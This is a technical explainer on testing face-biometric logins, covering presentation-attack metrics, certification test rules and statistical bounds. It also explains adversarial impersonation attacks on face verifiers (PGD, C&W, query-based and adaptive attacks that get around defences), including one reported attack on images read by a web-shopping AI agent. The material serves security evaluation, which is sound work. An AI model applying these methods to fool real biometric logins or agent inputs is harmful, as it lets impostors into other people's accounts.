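APCER_AP = the largest APCER among all tested species with attack potential at or below AP

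The words "at or below" matter because an attacker who can afford a silicone mask can also afford a photograph. The next table applies the same rule to IAPAR, using invented results for 150 presentations of each species.

| Species | Attack potential | Accepted | IAPAR of the species | Worst IAPAR up to this potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 4 | 3 | 2% | 2% |
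| Paper mask | 12 | 9 | 6% | 6% |
| Resin mask | 22 | 6 | 4% | 6% |
| Silicone mask | 33 | 45 | 30% | 30% |

The last column is already a series of error rates over attack strength. A bank can learn more from it than from the single worst rate of 30%, because it shows that attacks with low potential rarely work and that the serious weakness begins between 22 and 33 points. The series cannot fall as attack potential rises. For example, the resin mask requires more attack potential than the paper mask but works less often, so a sensible attacker would still use the paper one. FIDO's laboratories could report a short version of such a series from their existing tests, with one rate for Level A species and another for Levels A and B together.

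However, the series has only as many steps as the laboratory has species, so the data don't show what happens between the resin and silicone masks. The horizontal scale adds up different kinds of things, so two attacks with 20 points may have little in common, and going from 10 to 20 points may not take the same extra effort as going from 20 to 30.

The two scales are also not fully independent. Tekampe and colleagues rate access to the product during exploitation as "easy" if the artefact needs one to three tries and "difficult" if it needs more than 50. An unreliable artefact therefore gets a higher attack potential because it rarely succeeds. If a laboratory plots the artefact's low IAPAR at that higher potential, it counts the same unreliability twice. A series meant to show error rates against effort would be easier to interpret if the laboratory left the number of tries out of the effort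 score.

### What evaluators do when the standard artefacts fail

Common Criteria evaluators test presentation attack detection (PAD) in two ways. In functional testing, they check whether it meets its stated error rates, often with a standard set of artefacts. In vulnerability assessment, they try to defeat it. ISO/IEC warn that a product can do well in the functional test but still fail because of a "golden fake", an artefact that repeatedly gets past detection. As a basic rule, a product fails if evaluators find one repeatable attack within the chosen attack potential, even if it detects 99% of all other attacks.

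The Biometrics Security iTC, or BIO-iTC, has written detailed instructions for biometric unlocking. Under BIO-iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, the evaluator begins with every artefact in a shared "toolbox" for the relevant biometric and may not skip or change any. The evaluator then concentrates on the artefacts with the highest IAPAR. If none succeeded, the choice should fall on those that most resemble the target user, such as a higher-resolution photograph of the face. From there, the evaluator can vary three things:

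- the recipe, for instance the type of paper or the settings of a tool
- the person whose features the artefact copies
- the presentation, for instance the distance from the sensor, with more practice.

Much of this is trial and error, because the evaluator does not have to know how the detector works. Each new version must take about as much time and money as the original to stay within basic attack potential, and BIO-iTC expects both rounds of testing to finish within one week. An attacker who buys the same phone can practise for much longer. The time limit is still consistent with the grade, because months of preparation would raise the attack's score above the basic category.

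Standards differ on when an attack counts as repeatable. ISO/IEC describe a very stringent method in which two successes are enough, and CEN's draft also treats an attack that gets through twice as a vulnerability. BIO-iTC fail a product only if the evaluator can reliably reproduce an artefact whose IAPAR exceeds a maximum set by the developer. A product that a mask fools one time in thirty could therefore fail under the two-success rule but pass under BIO-iTC's.

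The functional round uses a simpler rule. Under BIO-iTC's 2020 toolbox instructions, the evaluator copies three people, makes three artefacts from each and presents every artefact ten times. An artefact with no more than one match passes. Two matches lead to ten more attempts, and a third match at any point fails the product. If the attempts are independent, an artefact with a 20% chance of matching on each attempt passes about 41% of the time. BIO-iTC partly make up for this by sending any artefact with even one match on to the penetration test, but this artefact still has about an 11% chance of producing no matches in its first ten attempts.

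Evaluators do not always test PAD. ISO/IEC state that the guidelines for biometrics include any PAD mechanism in the evaluation. But in a comment printed in the face recognition part of CEN's *European requirements for biometric products*, BIO-iTC reported six mobile devices whose evaluations, finished or under way, included no PAD testing. The PAD requirement was optional because the nations that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates had not agreed on how to assess PAD. BIO-iTC planned to make it mandatory. Unless a buyer has confirmed that the evaluation included PAD testing, a Common Criteria certificate for biometric unlocking is not evidence that anyone tried to fool the device, even with a photograph.

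### What zero successes prove

Suppose the laboratory presents one species n times and the system never accepts it. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If every presentation succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

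| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. Halving the bound takes twice as many trials, which is laborious when a person has to hold up a mask each time. The bound means that if the true rate were above 2.0%, a test of 150 trials would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate is below 2.0% with 95% probability, which would require an assumption about how good such products usually are.

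It is much easier to prove that an attack works than to prove that a system resists it. ISO/IEC notes that a laboratory does not need very many presentations to establish that an attack type reproducibly succeeds. Five acceptances in ten tries are enough for most purposes. Ten failures in ten tries, however, are still compatible with an artefact that works one time in four. Results near a pass mark are similarly uncertain. FIDO's 7% limit allows ten acceptances in 150, which at the same confidence is compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

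If no attack succeeds with any of the 14 species in a FIDO test, the 2.0% bound also holds for the worst species, because it too failed in all 150 of its transactions. The 0.14% bound obtained by pooling all 2,100 transactions applies only to the average over the laboratory's mixture of species, not to each species.

BIO-iTC requires developers to report the upper end of a confidence interval for ordinary matching error rates. For attacks with artefacts, its pass rule compares the measured IAPAR directly with the permitted maximum. A confidence bound would be more informative there, because the attack test usually has far fewer trials than the matching test.

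### Why 150 presentations may count as 15

The bound assumes independent trials, but attack tests are designed to reuse artefacts, so their trials aren't independent. FIDO's 150 transactions per species use each of 15 artefacts ten times. A badly made mask will probably fail all ten times, while an unusually convincing one may succeed most of the time. Presenting the same mask again therefore provides less information than presenting a new one.

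In the extreme case, the outcome depends only on the artefact or on the person it copies. Ten presentations of the same artefact then all give the same result, so n is the number of artefacts or people, not the number of presentations.

| Test of one species | If all presentations are independent | If the artefact decides the outcome | If the copied person decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO: 15 people, 15 artefacts, 150 presentations | 2.0% | 18% | 18% |
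| BIO-iTC: 3 people, 9 artefacts, 90 presentations | 3.3% | 28% | 63% |

The figures are 95% upper bounds after a test with no successes. In the last two columns, they apply to the share of artefacts or people for which the attack would work. Most tests lie between the extremes. To account for this, statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per artefact and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), 150 presentations count as about 41 independent ones, and the bound rises from 2.0% to about 7%. A laboratory could estimate the correlation if it saw some successes, but a clean test provides no information about it.

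Adding people to a test therefore usually provides more evidence than repeating presentations. Fifteen artefacts presented ten times each and 150 artefacts presented once each both give 150 presentations, but only the larger set would justify the 2.0% bound, and it would cost far more to make. Even then, the artefacts might share a maker, a batch of material, a test phone and the lighting of one room. ISO/IEC mention that artefacts vary within and between production runs, so masks from a different craftsman might succeed more often as a group. In CEN's draft, the laboratory also measures how closely the attacker, wearing the artefact, resembles the victim, because a few chance resemblances could change the result when the test crew is small.

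### An attacker who searches for a better species

These calculations cover only the species that the laboratory tested. Presenting the same photographs more times would tighten the bound for photographs but not for masks.

If n is the number of *species*, a laboratory that drew 14 at random from everything an attacker might build, and saw all of them fail, would get a 95% upper bound of about 19% on the share of working species. That bound is already weak, and it assumes a random draw, whereas laboratories choose species that they know about and can make.

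An attacker also needs only one species that works. Suppose that 1% of all feasible recipes defeat a certain phone nearly every time. A laboratory that tries 14 random recipes has about an 87% chance of missing all the working ones and reporting a clean test. An attacker who tries 300 recipes on his own phone of the same model has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which he can then use on other people's phones. Penetration testing reduces this advantage because the evaluator also adapts the artefacts to whatever nearly worked. How much it helps depends on the evaluator's skill and the time left in that one week, and the formula for the bound includes neither.

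## How is the worst-case accuracy of a face verifier measured?

Laboratories have to build masks by hand to test them, but a program can search for computed changes to an image that make a verifier fail. Researchers use such programs to estimate robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a verifier decides correctly under every change within the budget. A single harmful change makes a case count as wrong, so the estimate is too high if the program misses cases where one exists.

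Random trials are a poor way to measure worst-case accuracy because they can easily miss a rare fault that an attacker would deliberately look for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

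### Impersonation as an optimisation problem

Suppose Ben wants to pass as Anna by changing his own photograph x. As in the optimisation problem from the first section, he looks for the x′ within the budget that minimises D(x′, xʳ), the feature distance to her photograph xʳ. He succeeds if this minimum distance is below the threshold δ. Otherwise, the verifier is robust on this pair. Its robust accuracy against impersonation is the share of different-person pairs on which it is robust.

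Finding the best x′ exactly is usually too hard, because D depends on tens of thousands of pixel values through a large neural network. An attack returns a permitted image that may not be the best one. If that image matches Anna, the pair is certainly vulnerable, but if it doesn't, a better search might still find one that does.

A verifier with a high robust accuracy, like one with a low IAPAR, may make more errors on honest users, so testers also report its accuracy on unmodified images, called clean accuracy. Tests may give Ben more help than he would have in practice. In the *RobFR* benchmark, Yang and colleagues use the same photograph of the victim to guide the attack and to score it. A real login would compare Ben's image with the template from Anna's enrolment, which he has probably never seen. An image that barely matches one photograph of her may not match another.

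### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of D, which tells him for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would bring the features closer to Anna's. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information repeatedly. At each step it moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction, then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

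x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ − α · sign(∇D(x′ₜ, xʳ)))

where α is the step size and "clip" does the pulling back. The next table follows an invented four-pixel image with a budget of 4 grey levels, a step size of 3 and a threshold of 1.432.

| Stage | Pixel values | Distance to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's photograph | 100, 150, 200, 50 | 1.90 |
| After step 1 | 103, 147, 203, 47 | 1.62 |
| Step 2 before clipping | 106, 144, 200, 44 | outside the budget |
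| Step 2 after clipping | 104, 146, 200, 46 | 1.41, a match |

The third pixel became brighter in step 1 and darker in step 2 because changing the image changed the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one large step, so it cannot make such corrections. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack.

PGD can get stuck at an image where every small step makes the attack less effective, even though a more effective image exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore start it from several random points. They also have to run it for enough steps. According to the guidelines, strong white-box attacks should need up to 100 or 1,000 steps on common image classification datasets with a budget of 8 grey levels.

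### The Carlini–Wagner attack with a threshold

PGD takes the budget as given and reduces the distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) instead looks for the smallest change that works, which makes it a minimum-norm attack. Its original version relies on the scores that a classifier assigns to its possible answers. A face verifier produces no such scores, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the objective in terms of the distance and the threshold. They print the version for evasion, and reversing the difference gives the one for impersonation:

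minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(D(x′, xʳ) − δ, 0)

The first term penalizes the ℓ2 size of the change. The second penalizes a failure to match, and is zero when the distance is at or below the threshold. The constant c sets the balance between them. Three invented candidates, again with δ = 1.432, show why the value of c matters.

| Candidate | Size squared | Distance | Total cost if c = 10 | Total cost if c = 20 |
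|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 0 | 1.90 | 4.68 | 9.36 |
| Small change, no match | 4 | 1.60 | 5.68 | 7.36 |
| Larger change, match | 5 | 1.40 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With c = 10, the unchanged photograph minimizes the attack's objective, so the attack fails even though a working change exists. With c = 20, the attack finds that change. A tester who fixed c at 10 might conclude that the verifier was robust on this pair, so the attack searches over c as well as over images.

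### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient of the target model, but he can transfer an attack from a substitute model or send queries to the target. If the target returns similarity scores, he can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when he alters the image slightly. If it returns only "accept" or "reject", he can start from an image that the system accepts and gradually move it towards his own photograph while keeping it accepted. Carlini and colleagues note that this kind of attack often finds changes nearly as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. It is not unusual for a black-box attack to need more than 100,000 queries.

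Disabling biometric login after at most 100 consecutive failures, as NIST's rule requires, would stop most such attacks long before they finished. Attackers can still practise on their own phones, and some need far fewer queries. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) sent a single batch of 100 faces to Amazon's face comparison service and used the returned scores to construct new faces. More than 93% of the new faces matched the intended person at the service's default threshold, despite looking visibly different. The attack generates a whole face instead of making a bounded change to an existing one, so robust accuracy at any small ε would not cover it.

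Transfer attacks are easy to run, but their success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between models with similar architectures. A failed transfer attack may therefore mean only that the tester chose an unsuitable substitute.

### Taking the worst result for each case

Different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose a verifier correctly rejects ten pairs of different people, and a tester runs three attacks with the same budget.

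| Attack | Pairs that become a match | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| C&W, counting only changes within the budget | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Query-based attack | 4, 8 | 80% |
| Worst result for each pair | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 40% |

The last row is the one to report, because robust accuracy depends on whether *any* permitted change succeeds. Averaging the attacks would give 67% and mislead in the same way as averaging over attack species. Reporting the strongest single attack would give 60% and ignore pairs that only another attack can break. Carlini and colleagues recommend the case-by-case figure, although they say the strongest single attack often comes close to it in practice.

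Even 40% may be too high. If a permitted change also makes the verifier wrong on pair 7, but none of the three attacks finds it, the true robust accuracy is at most 30%. On a fixed set of images, adding an attack can lower the estimate but never raise it. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a guaranteed lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is a ready-made ensemble of this kind for image classifiers. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-norm attack, and a query-based attack that needs no gradients. It runs them in turn, trying each attack only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. The fixed settings make results easier to compare, because a researcher cannot weaken the attack by choosing poor ones. For a face verifier, however, the tester has to replace the objectives based on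 class scores with one based on D and δ, so the resulting accuracy is not directly comparable with published AutoAttack results.

### What RobFR found in 2020

Yang and colleagues tested 15 undefended face models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. For each white-box attack on the models, they searched for the smallest change that made the attack succeed on each pair of faces, then took the median size. A median of 1 means the attack could turn half of the different-person pairs into a match with a change of size 1 or less.

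The benchmark divides the ordinary ℓ2 size by the square root of the number of pixel values, so that images of different sizes are comparable. A size of 1 on this scale corresponds to a typical change of about one grey level per pixel value. For a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, 0.67 is about 130 in ordinary ℓ2, and 1.16 is about 225. The ℓ∞ figures are in ordinary grey levels.

The table gives median minimum changes for impersonation. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.

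| Models | ℓ2 under BIM | ℓ2 under C&W | ℓ∞ under BIM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 undefended | 0.41–0.73 | 0.39–0.71 | 0.77–1.41 | 98.2–99.7% |
| JPEG compression | 1.16 | 0.67 | 2.23 | 99.6% |
| Fewer grey levels | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 99.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2.20 | 2.02 | 4.77 | 99.4% |
| 6 adversarially trained | 2.34–2.73 | 1.93–2.51 | 10.0–12.7 | 85.0–91.3% |

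The JPEG defence compresses each image before recognition to try to remove the perturbation. Under BIM, its median of 1.16 is well above every undefended model's. Under C&W, it falls to 0.67, within the range of the undefended models. Part of the difference could come from the longer search, since C&W had 100 steps and BIM only 20. But the undefended models hardly changed between the two attacks, which suggests that JPEG obstructed BIM more than it removed the vulnerability. The benchmark has no C&W result for ℓ∞, where the JPEG defence still appears to help.

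Adversarial training was much more effective. It computes attacks against the model during training and trains the model to recognise the altered faces. The ℓ∞ median rose from about 1 grey level to 10 or more. In ℓ2, under C&W, the gain was smaller, from at most 0.71 to about 2 or 2.5. The larger gain in ℓ∞ is unsurprising, because the models had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 grey levels.

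Clean accuracy fell from over 99% for most undefended models to about 91% for the two best adversarially trained ones, a large drop for a login system. On the benchmark's 6,000 pairs, 99.6% accuracy means about 24 wrong decisions and 91.3% means about 520. An operator who tightened the threshold to keep strangers out would probably turn away many honest users.

The figure of about 10 grey levels is also an upper bound. All the ℓ∞ attacks follow the sign of the gradient, much like the attack used in training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the attack it trained on tends to overestimate its robustness. The result for random resizing and padding is even more doubtful. Against ℓ2 attacks, this defence is nearly as robust as adversarial training, with almost no loss of accuracy. But attacks on randomised defences often fail unless they average over the defence's random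 choices, and Yang and colleagues do not describe doing this.

They also attacked the two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, with images computed on other models. Impersonation succeeded in 65.0% of cases against Microsoft's service and less often against Tencent's. These results are for the services as they were in 2020, so current versions would need a new test.

### The threshold can change the result

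Yang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best overall accuracy on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. A bank would use a stricter threshold, so Ben would need a larger change to get close enough to Anna's features. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates the effort of attacking a strict login.

The choice of threshold may even determine whether impersonation or evasion is harder. For 14 of the 15 undefended models, the median C&W change was smaller for impersonation than for evasion, although the benchmark describes impersonation as generally harder. This is probably because the most accurate threshold lies close to the distances between images of different people, so an impersonator needs only a small change. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and evasion easier.

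More recent tests have a related problem. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods for altering photographs so that face recognition fails or identifies someone else. The methods are meant to protect privacy, but they solve the same optimisation problems as an attacker. Ten of them used the same four thresholds, which supposedly correspond to a false match rate of 1%. On whole photographs, these thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs showing different people.

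Correcting the threshold, with the images unchanged, more than halved the success rates of two impersonation methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues ran themselves, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. Even the corrected threshold allows a false match rate 100 times the limit that NIST sets for logins.

Published attack success rates for face models therefore need a baseline. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), a paper on an impersonation attack, unmodified faces already matched the wrong person in 4.31% of cases on average, and in 13.6% for one combination of model and dataset. An established transfer attack reached 41.41%. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports an average of 46.35% for transferred PGD, ranging from 18.59% to 75.38% depending on the model and dataset. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, *Adv-CPG* states the inherited thresholds, and its results for one method differ by up to 23.7 percentage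 points from another paper's for the same method, dataset and nominal thresholds. Such figures show that transfer attacks work against ordinary face models, but they are not precise enough to rank two models that differ by ten percentage points.

### The camera pipeline belongs in the test

Before recognition, a deployed system finds the face, aligns it and crops the image. A test that omits these steps may attack an image that the model would never receive. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) computed evasion attacks with one face detector and scored them with another, using the same recognition model, ArcFace, throughout. One attack succeeded 100% of the time when the detectors matched and 22% of the time in the mismatched combination that was worst for the attack.

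Testing a verifier with an attack that ignores detection, alignment and cropping can make it look more robust than it is. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that a standard transfer attack for evasion succeeded 54.8% of the time when they fed whole photographs to the models, but only 24.4% of the time when the same files first went through those steps. When they included alignment in the optimisation, success in the full pipeline rose to 74.6%.

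The same correction may matter less for impersonation. After recalibration, one of the two impersonation methods showed no clear loss in the full pipeline, and the other did slightly better. This evidence is limited, so a login test should measure impersonation directly in the full pipeline.

### The 2025 challenge on secure face recognition

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-track competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In the detection track, systems had to decide whether an image was clean or adversarial. In the resilience track, they had to keep recognising people correctly despite the attacks.

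The organisers gave participants images from two public collections, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, and altered versions made with ten attack methods. These included PGD-like attacks, C&W and an evolutionary search without gradients. For the final test they kept back 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs, and applied four methods:

- PI-FGSM, a gradient attack that concentrates its changes in patches and was also among the ten training methods
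- SI-FGSM, a gradient attack that uses several scaled versions of the image
- a grid of black lines over the face
- manipulation of the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible damage.

Three of the four were therefore new to the participants. The organisers computed the gradient attacks on one public ArcFace model and hoped they would transfer to the competing systems.

The organisers report detection results as APCER and BPCER, terms from the ISO/IEC presentation attack standard, although no attack was presented to a camera. They also give one APCER for the whole attack set, whereas the standard calls for a separate APCER for each attack species.

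| Detection entry | Attack images missed (APCER) | Clean images flagged (BPCER) | Combined rank score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 16 |

BioLab's winning network learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks and added up their scores. It also performed well on the new attacks. Team-Roma's detector was weak against the black grid. It would give a random grid image a higher attack score than a random clean image only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all attacks the figure was almost 99%, so the overall score again did not show how weak the detector was on its worst species.

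In the resilience track, the organisers measured the attack success rate and the equal error rate (EER), and combined them as (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate). The EER is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

| Resilience entry | EER on clean images | EER under attack | Attack success, all attacks | Impersonation success, PI-FGSM / SI-FGSM | Score |
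|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.11% | 25.93% | 30.84% | 19.84% / 6.10% | 0.512 |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.90% | 34.35% | 35.44% | 13.87% / 10.86% | 0.424 |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.11% | 34.71% | 35.78% | 14.07% / 11.18% | 0.419 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.24% | 49.62% | 52.50% | 46.82% / 47.08% | 0.239 |

Team-Roma won with a well-known face model and a simple defence, blurring the image slightly before recognition. Its worst results came from two evasion attacks, damaged bits (81.75%) and the black grid (71.09%), but evasion matters less for a login. Against PI-FGSM impersonation, the two Gradient Ascent entries had lower attack success rates than the winner. A bank would therefore learn more from the impersonation results than from the final ranking.

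The differences between entries in that column partly reflect how good each matcher was before any attack. SaeidUCC's entry used adversarial training, and impersonation succeeded against it about 47% of the time. But its EER was already 39% on clean images, so most of that success may reflect a poor matcher, and the result is weak evidence against adversarial training. None of the entries came close to the accuracy of a commercial login.

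The organisers fixed the attacks without knowing which defences they would face, so none of the attacks targeted Team-Roma's blur, for example. Blurring is a smooth operation, so an attacker who knew about it could include it in the gradient calculation and look for a change that survives the blur. The 6.10% success rate is a fair estimate for someone who sends these ready-made images, but an attacker who adapts to the blur might do much better. The detectors' results have the same limitation, because the attacks were not designed to evade detection.

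### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the model any safer. This is called gradient masking. JPEG compression, for example, rounds off fine detail, so a very small change to a pixel may not change the compressed image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD cannot use it to find an attack, although larger changes that fool the model may still exist.

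An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence includes a step such as JPEG compression, the attacker can run the real compression when testing an image but ignore it when computing the gradient. This approximation works because a compressed photograph looks much like the original. If the defence adds noise or resizes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that usually works. Testers should then score the result on fresh draws, since the attacker cannot choose which draw the system will use.

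JPEG compression, a published defence, failed this kind of test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. The system was right on 40.0% of 60 pages when the attacker did not know about the compression, but accuracy fell to 8.3% under an adaptive attack. The 95% intervals, roughly 28% to 52% and 2% to 17%, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The images were not faces, but the result agrees with the drop that Yang and colleagues found for JPEG on face models.

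More elaborate defences have had similar problems. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. The heavy computation needed to get gradients through its many steps had discouraged testers from trying gradient-based attacks, but the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that broke such defences by computing the gradient through the whole process in segments to save memory.

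A fair test of a repaired defence also needs a new attack designed against that defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) discusses a compression-based defence whose developers improved on a broken predecessor but tested the new version only with the attack that had broken the old one.

A white-box test assumes that the attacker knows the verifier's code and parameters, even if criminals rarely do. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with the long-standing cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if everything except a small, replaceable secret becomes public. A blur filter is hard to keep secret once it runs on millions of phones, and replacing it after a leak would require updating all of them. A white-box figure may understate the verifier's accuracy against today's criminals, but it is useful mainly because it does not depend on what they currently know.

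### Checks that expose a weak evaluation

Some signs of a faulty attack are visible from the results alone. The following checks come from Carlini and colleagues, adapted here to impersonation.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an attack of many steps with a single-step one | Many steps succeed at least as often | Bad step size or masked gradients |
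| Increase the budget | Success never falls | An error in the attack |
| Remove the budget | Success reaches 100%, since Ben could submit Anna's photograph | The attack is not really optimising |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The search stopped too early |
| Add transfer, query-based and random-noise attacks | They succeed less often than white-box attacks and break few additional images | Masked gradients |
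| Switch off the randomness in a random defence | The attack succeeds | An error in the attack |
| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds on the ordinary model | An error in the attack |

*RobFR* passes the first of these checks because, in every row for a defended model, the attacks with many steps found smaller changes than the single-step attack. But Yang and colleagues report only gradient-based attacks on the nine defended models, so their results cannot rule out masked gradients in those models. The IJCB challenge had no white-box attacks on the entries, so its results cannot be checked by comparing white-box and black-box attacks.

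Carlini and colleagues stress that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list. An attack may behave sensibly in all these respects and still miss a weakness that would defeat the defence. They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model so that outsiders can try attacks the developers did not think of. In 2019 they estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A high robust accuracy therefore deserves more trust if independent attackers have tried and failed to lower it than if only the defence's developers have tried.

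## What does a curve over attack strengths show that a single test does not?

Robust accuracy is measured at one perturbation budget, which the tester chooses. Suppose a verifier rejects every impostor who changes their image by up to 4 grey levels. It might accept all of them at 5, or none until 20, and the result at 4 would be the same. A robustness curve distinguishes these cases by plotting robust accuracy against attack strength, usually the size of the change. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves to replace tests at single budgets. Other researchers call them security evaluation curves or robustness–perturbation curves.

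### One number for each pair

Let dᵢ be the smallest change with which the impostor in pair i gets a match. The verifier is robust on that pair at budget ε if dᵢ > ε, so the curve is

ρ(ε) = (number of pairs with dᵢ > ε) ÷ (number of pairs)

For pairs of different people, the curve starts at one minus the false match rate, because at ε = 0 the impostor submits an unaltered photograph. As ε increases, the curve can only fall or stay level. A stricter threshold δ can only raise the curve, so a curve for impersonation means little without the false non-match rate at the same threshold.

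A tester who knows every dᵢ can find the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the inputs whose dᵢ exceeds it. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for this reason in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), since one run covers all budgets. PGD gives only one point of the curve per run. To get dᵢ with PGD, the tester has to repeat the attack in a binary search over ε, as Yang and colleagues did for face pairs.

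The Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues takes gradient steps like PGD but adjusts the budget after each one. Until it first succeeds, it uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and sets the budget to match. It then shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it slightly after each failure. These adjustments become smaller over time, so the budget settles near the smallest change with which the attack can succeed. The attack targets image classifiers, but a tester could adapt it to a verifier by making it push D(x′, xʳ) − δ below zero. The next table shows an invented run with the threshold at 1.432.

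| Step | Budget in grey levels | Distance to Anna | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.50 | The gradient suggests one more level |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.38, a match | Shrink by 10% |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.42, a match | Shrink by 6% |
| 4 | 4.23 | 1.45 | Enlarge by 3% |
| 5 | 4.36 | 1.43, a match | Stop |

The attack finds a match for this pair at 4.36, but a better search might find one at 3.9. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one at every budget.

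### Two verifiers whose curves cross

Suppose a tester attacks two verifiers with the same ten pairs of different people and finds these smallest changes, in grey levels:

- System A: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 10, 10, 12
- System B: 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6

| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, robust accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
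| B, robust accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

B leads by 100% to 50% at a budget of 3, but A leads by 50% to 0% at 8, so either vendor could publish a truthful comparison that makes the other product look much worse. The median smallest change, a measure that Yang and colleagues report for face models, is 6 for A and 5 for B. It favours A and does not show that half of A's pairs fail at 3.

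For a login, the choice between A and B depends on how large a change an attacker can get to the matcher. If changes of 8 get through as easily as changes of 3, B is useless, while A still stops half of the impostors. If another part of the system reliably catches changes above 3, B is the better choice because it stops every impostor, which A does not. The matcher cannot enforce this limit, so a bank that relies on B's lead at 3 needs evidence that another control enforces it.

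The left end of the curve also matters because attackers can choose their targets. Someone with a list of stolen account names would try the easiest pairs first. Against A, a change of 1 is enough to break into the first two customers' accounts, even though a third customer's is safe up to 12.

Real models can change places in the same way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Their ℓ∞ results for four training methods, converted from error rates to robust accuracy, are as follows.

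| Training method | 1 grey level | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at an attack budget of 1 grey level and last at 8, and researchers commonly use budgets in this range. Risse and colleagues also prove that testing at any fixed set of budgets can mislead. For any two sets with no budget in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Yet of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

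The choice of attack budget can lead to contradictory findings. One research group found Transformers, a newer type of network, more robust than convolutional networks, while another found no advantage. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the conflict to the different budgets in the two benchmarks.

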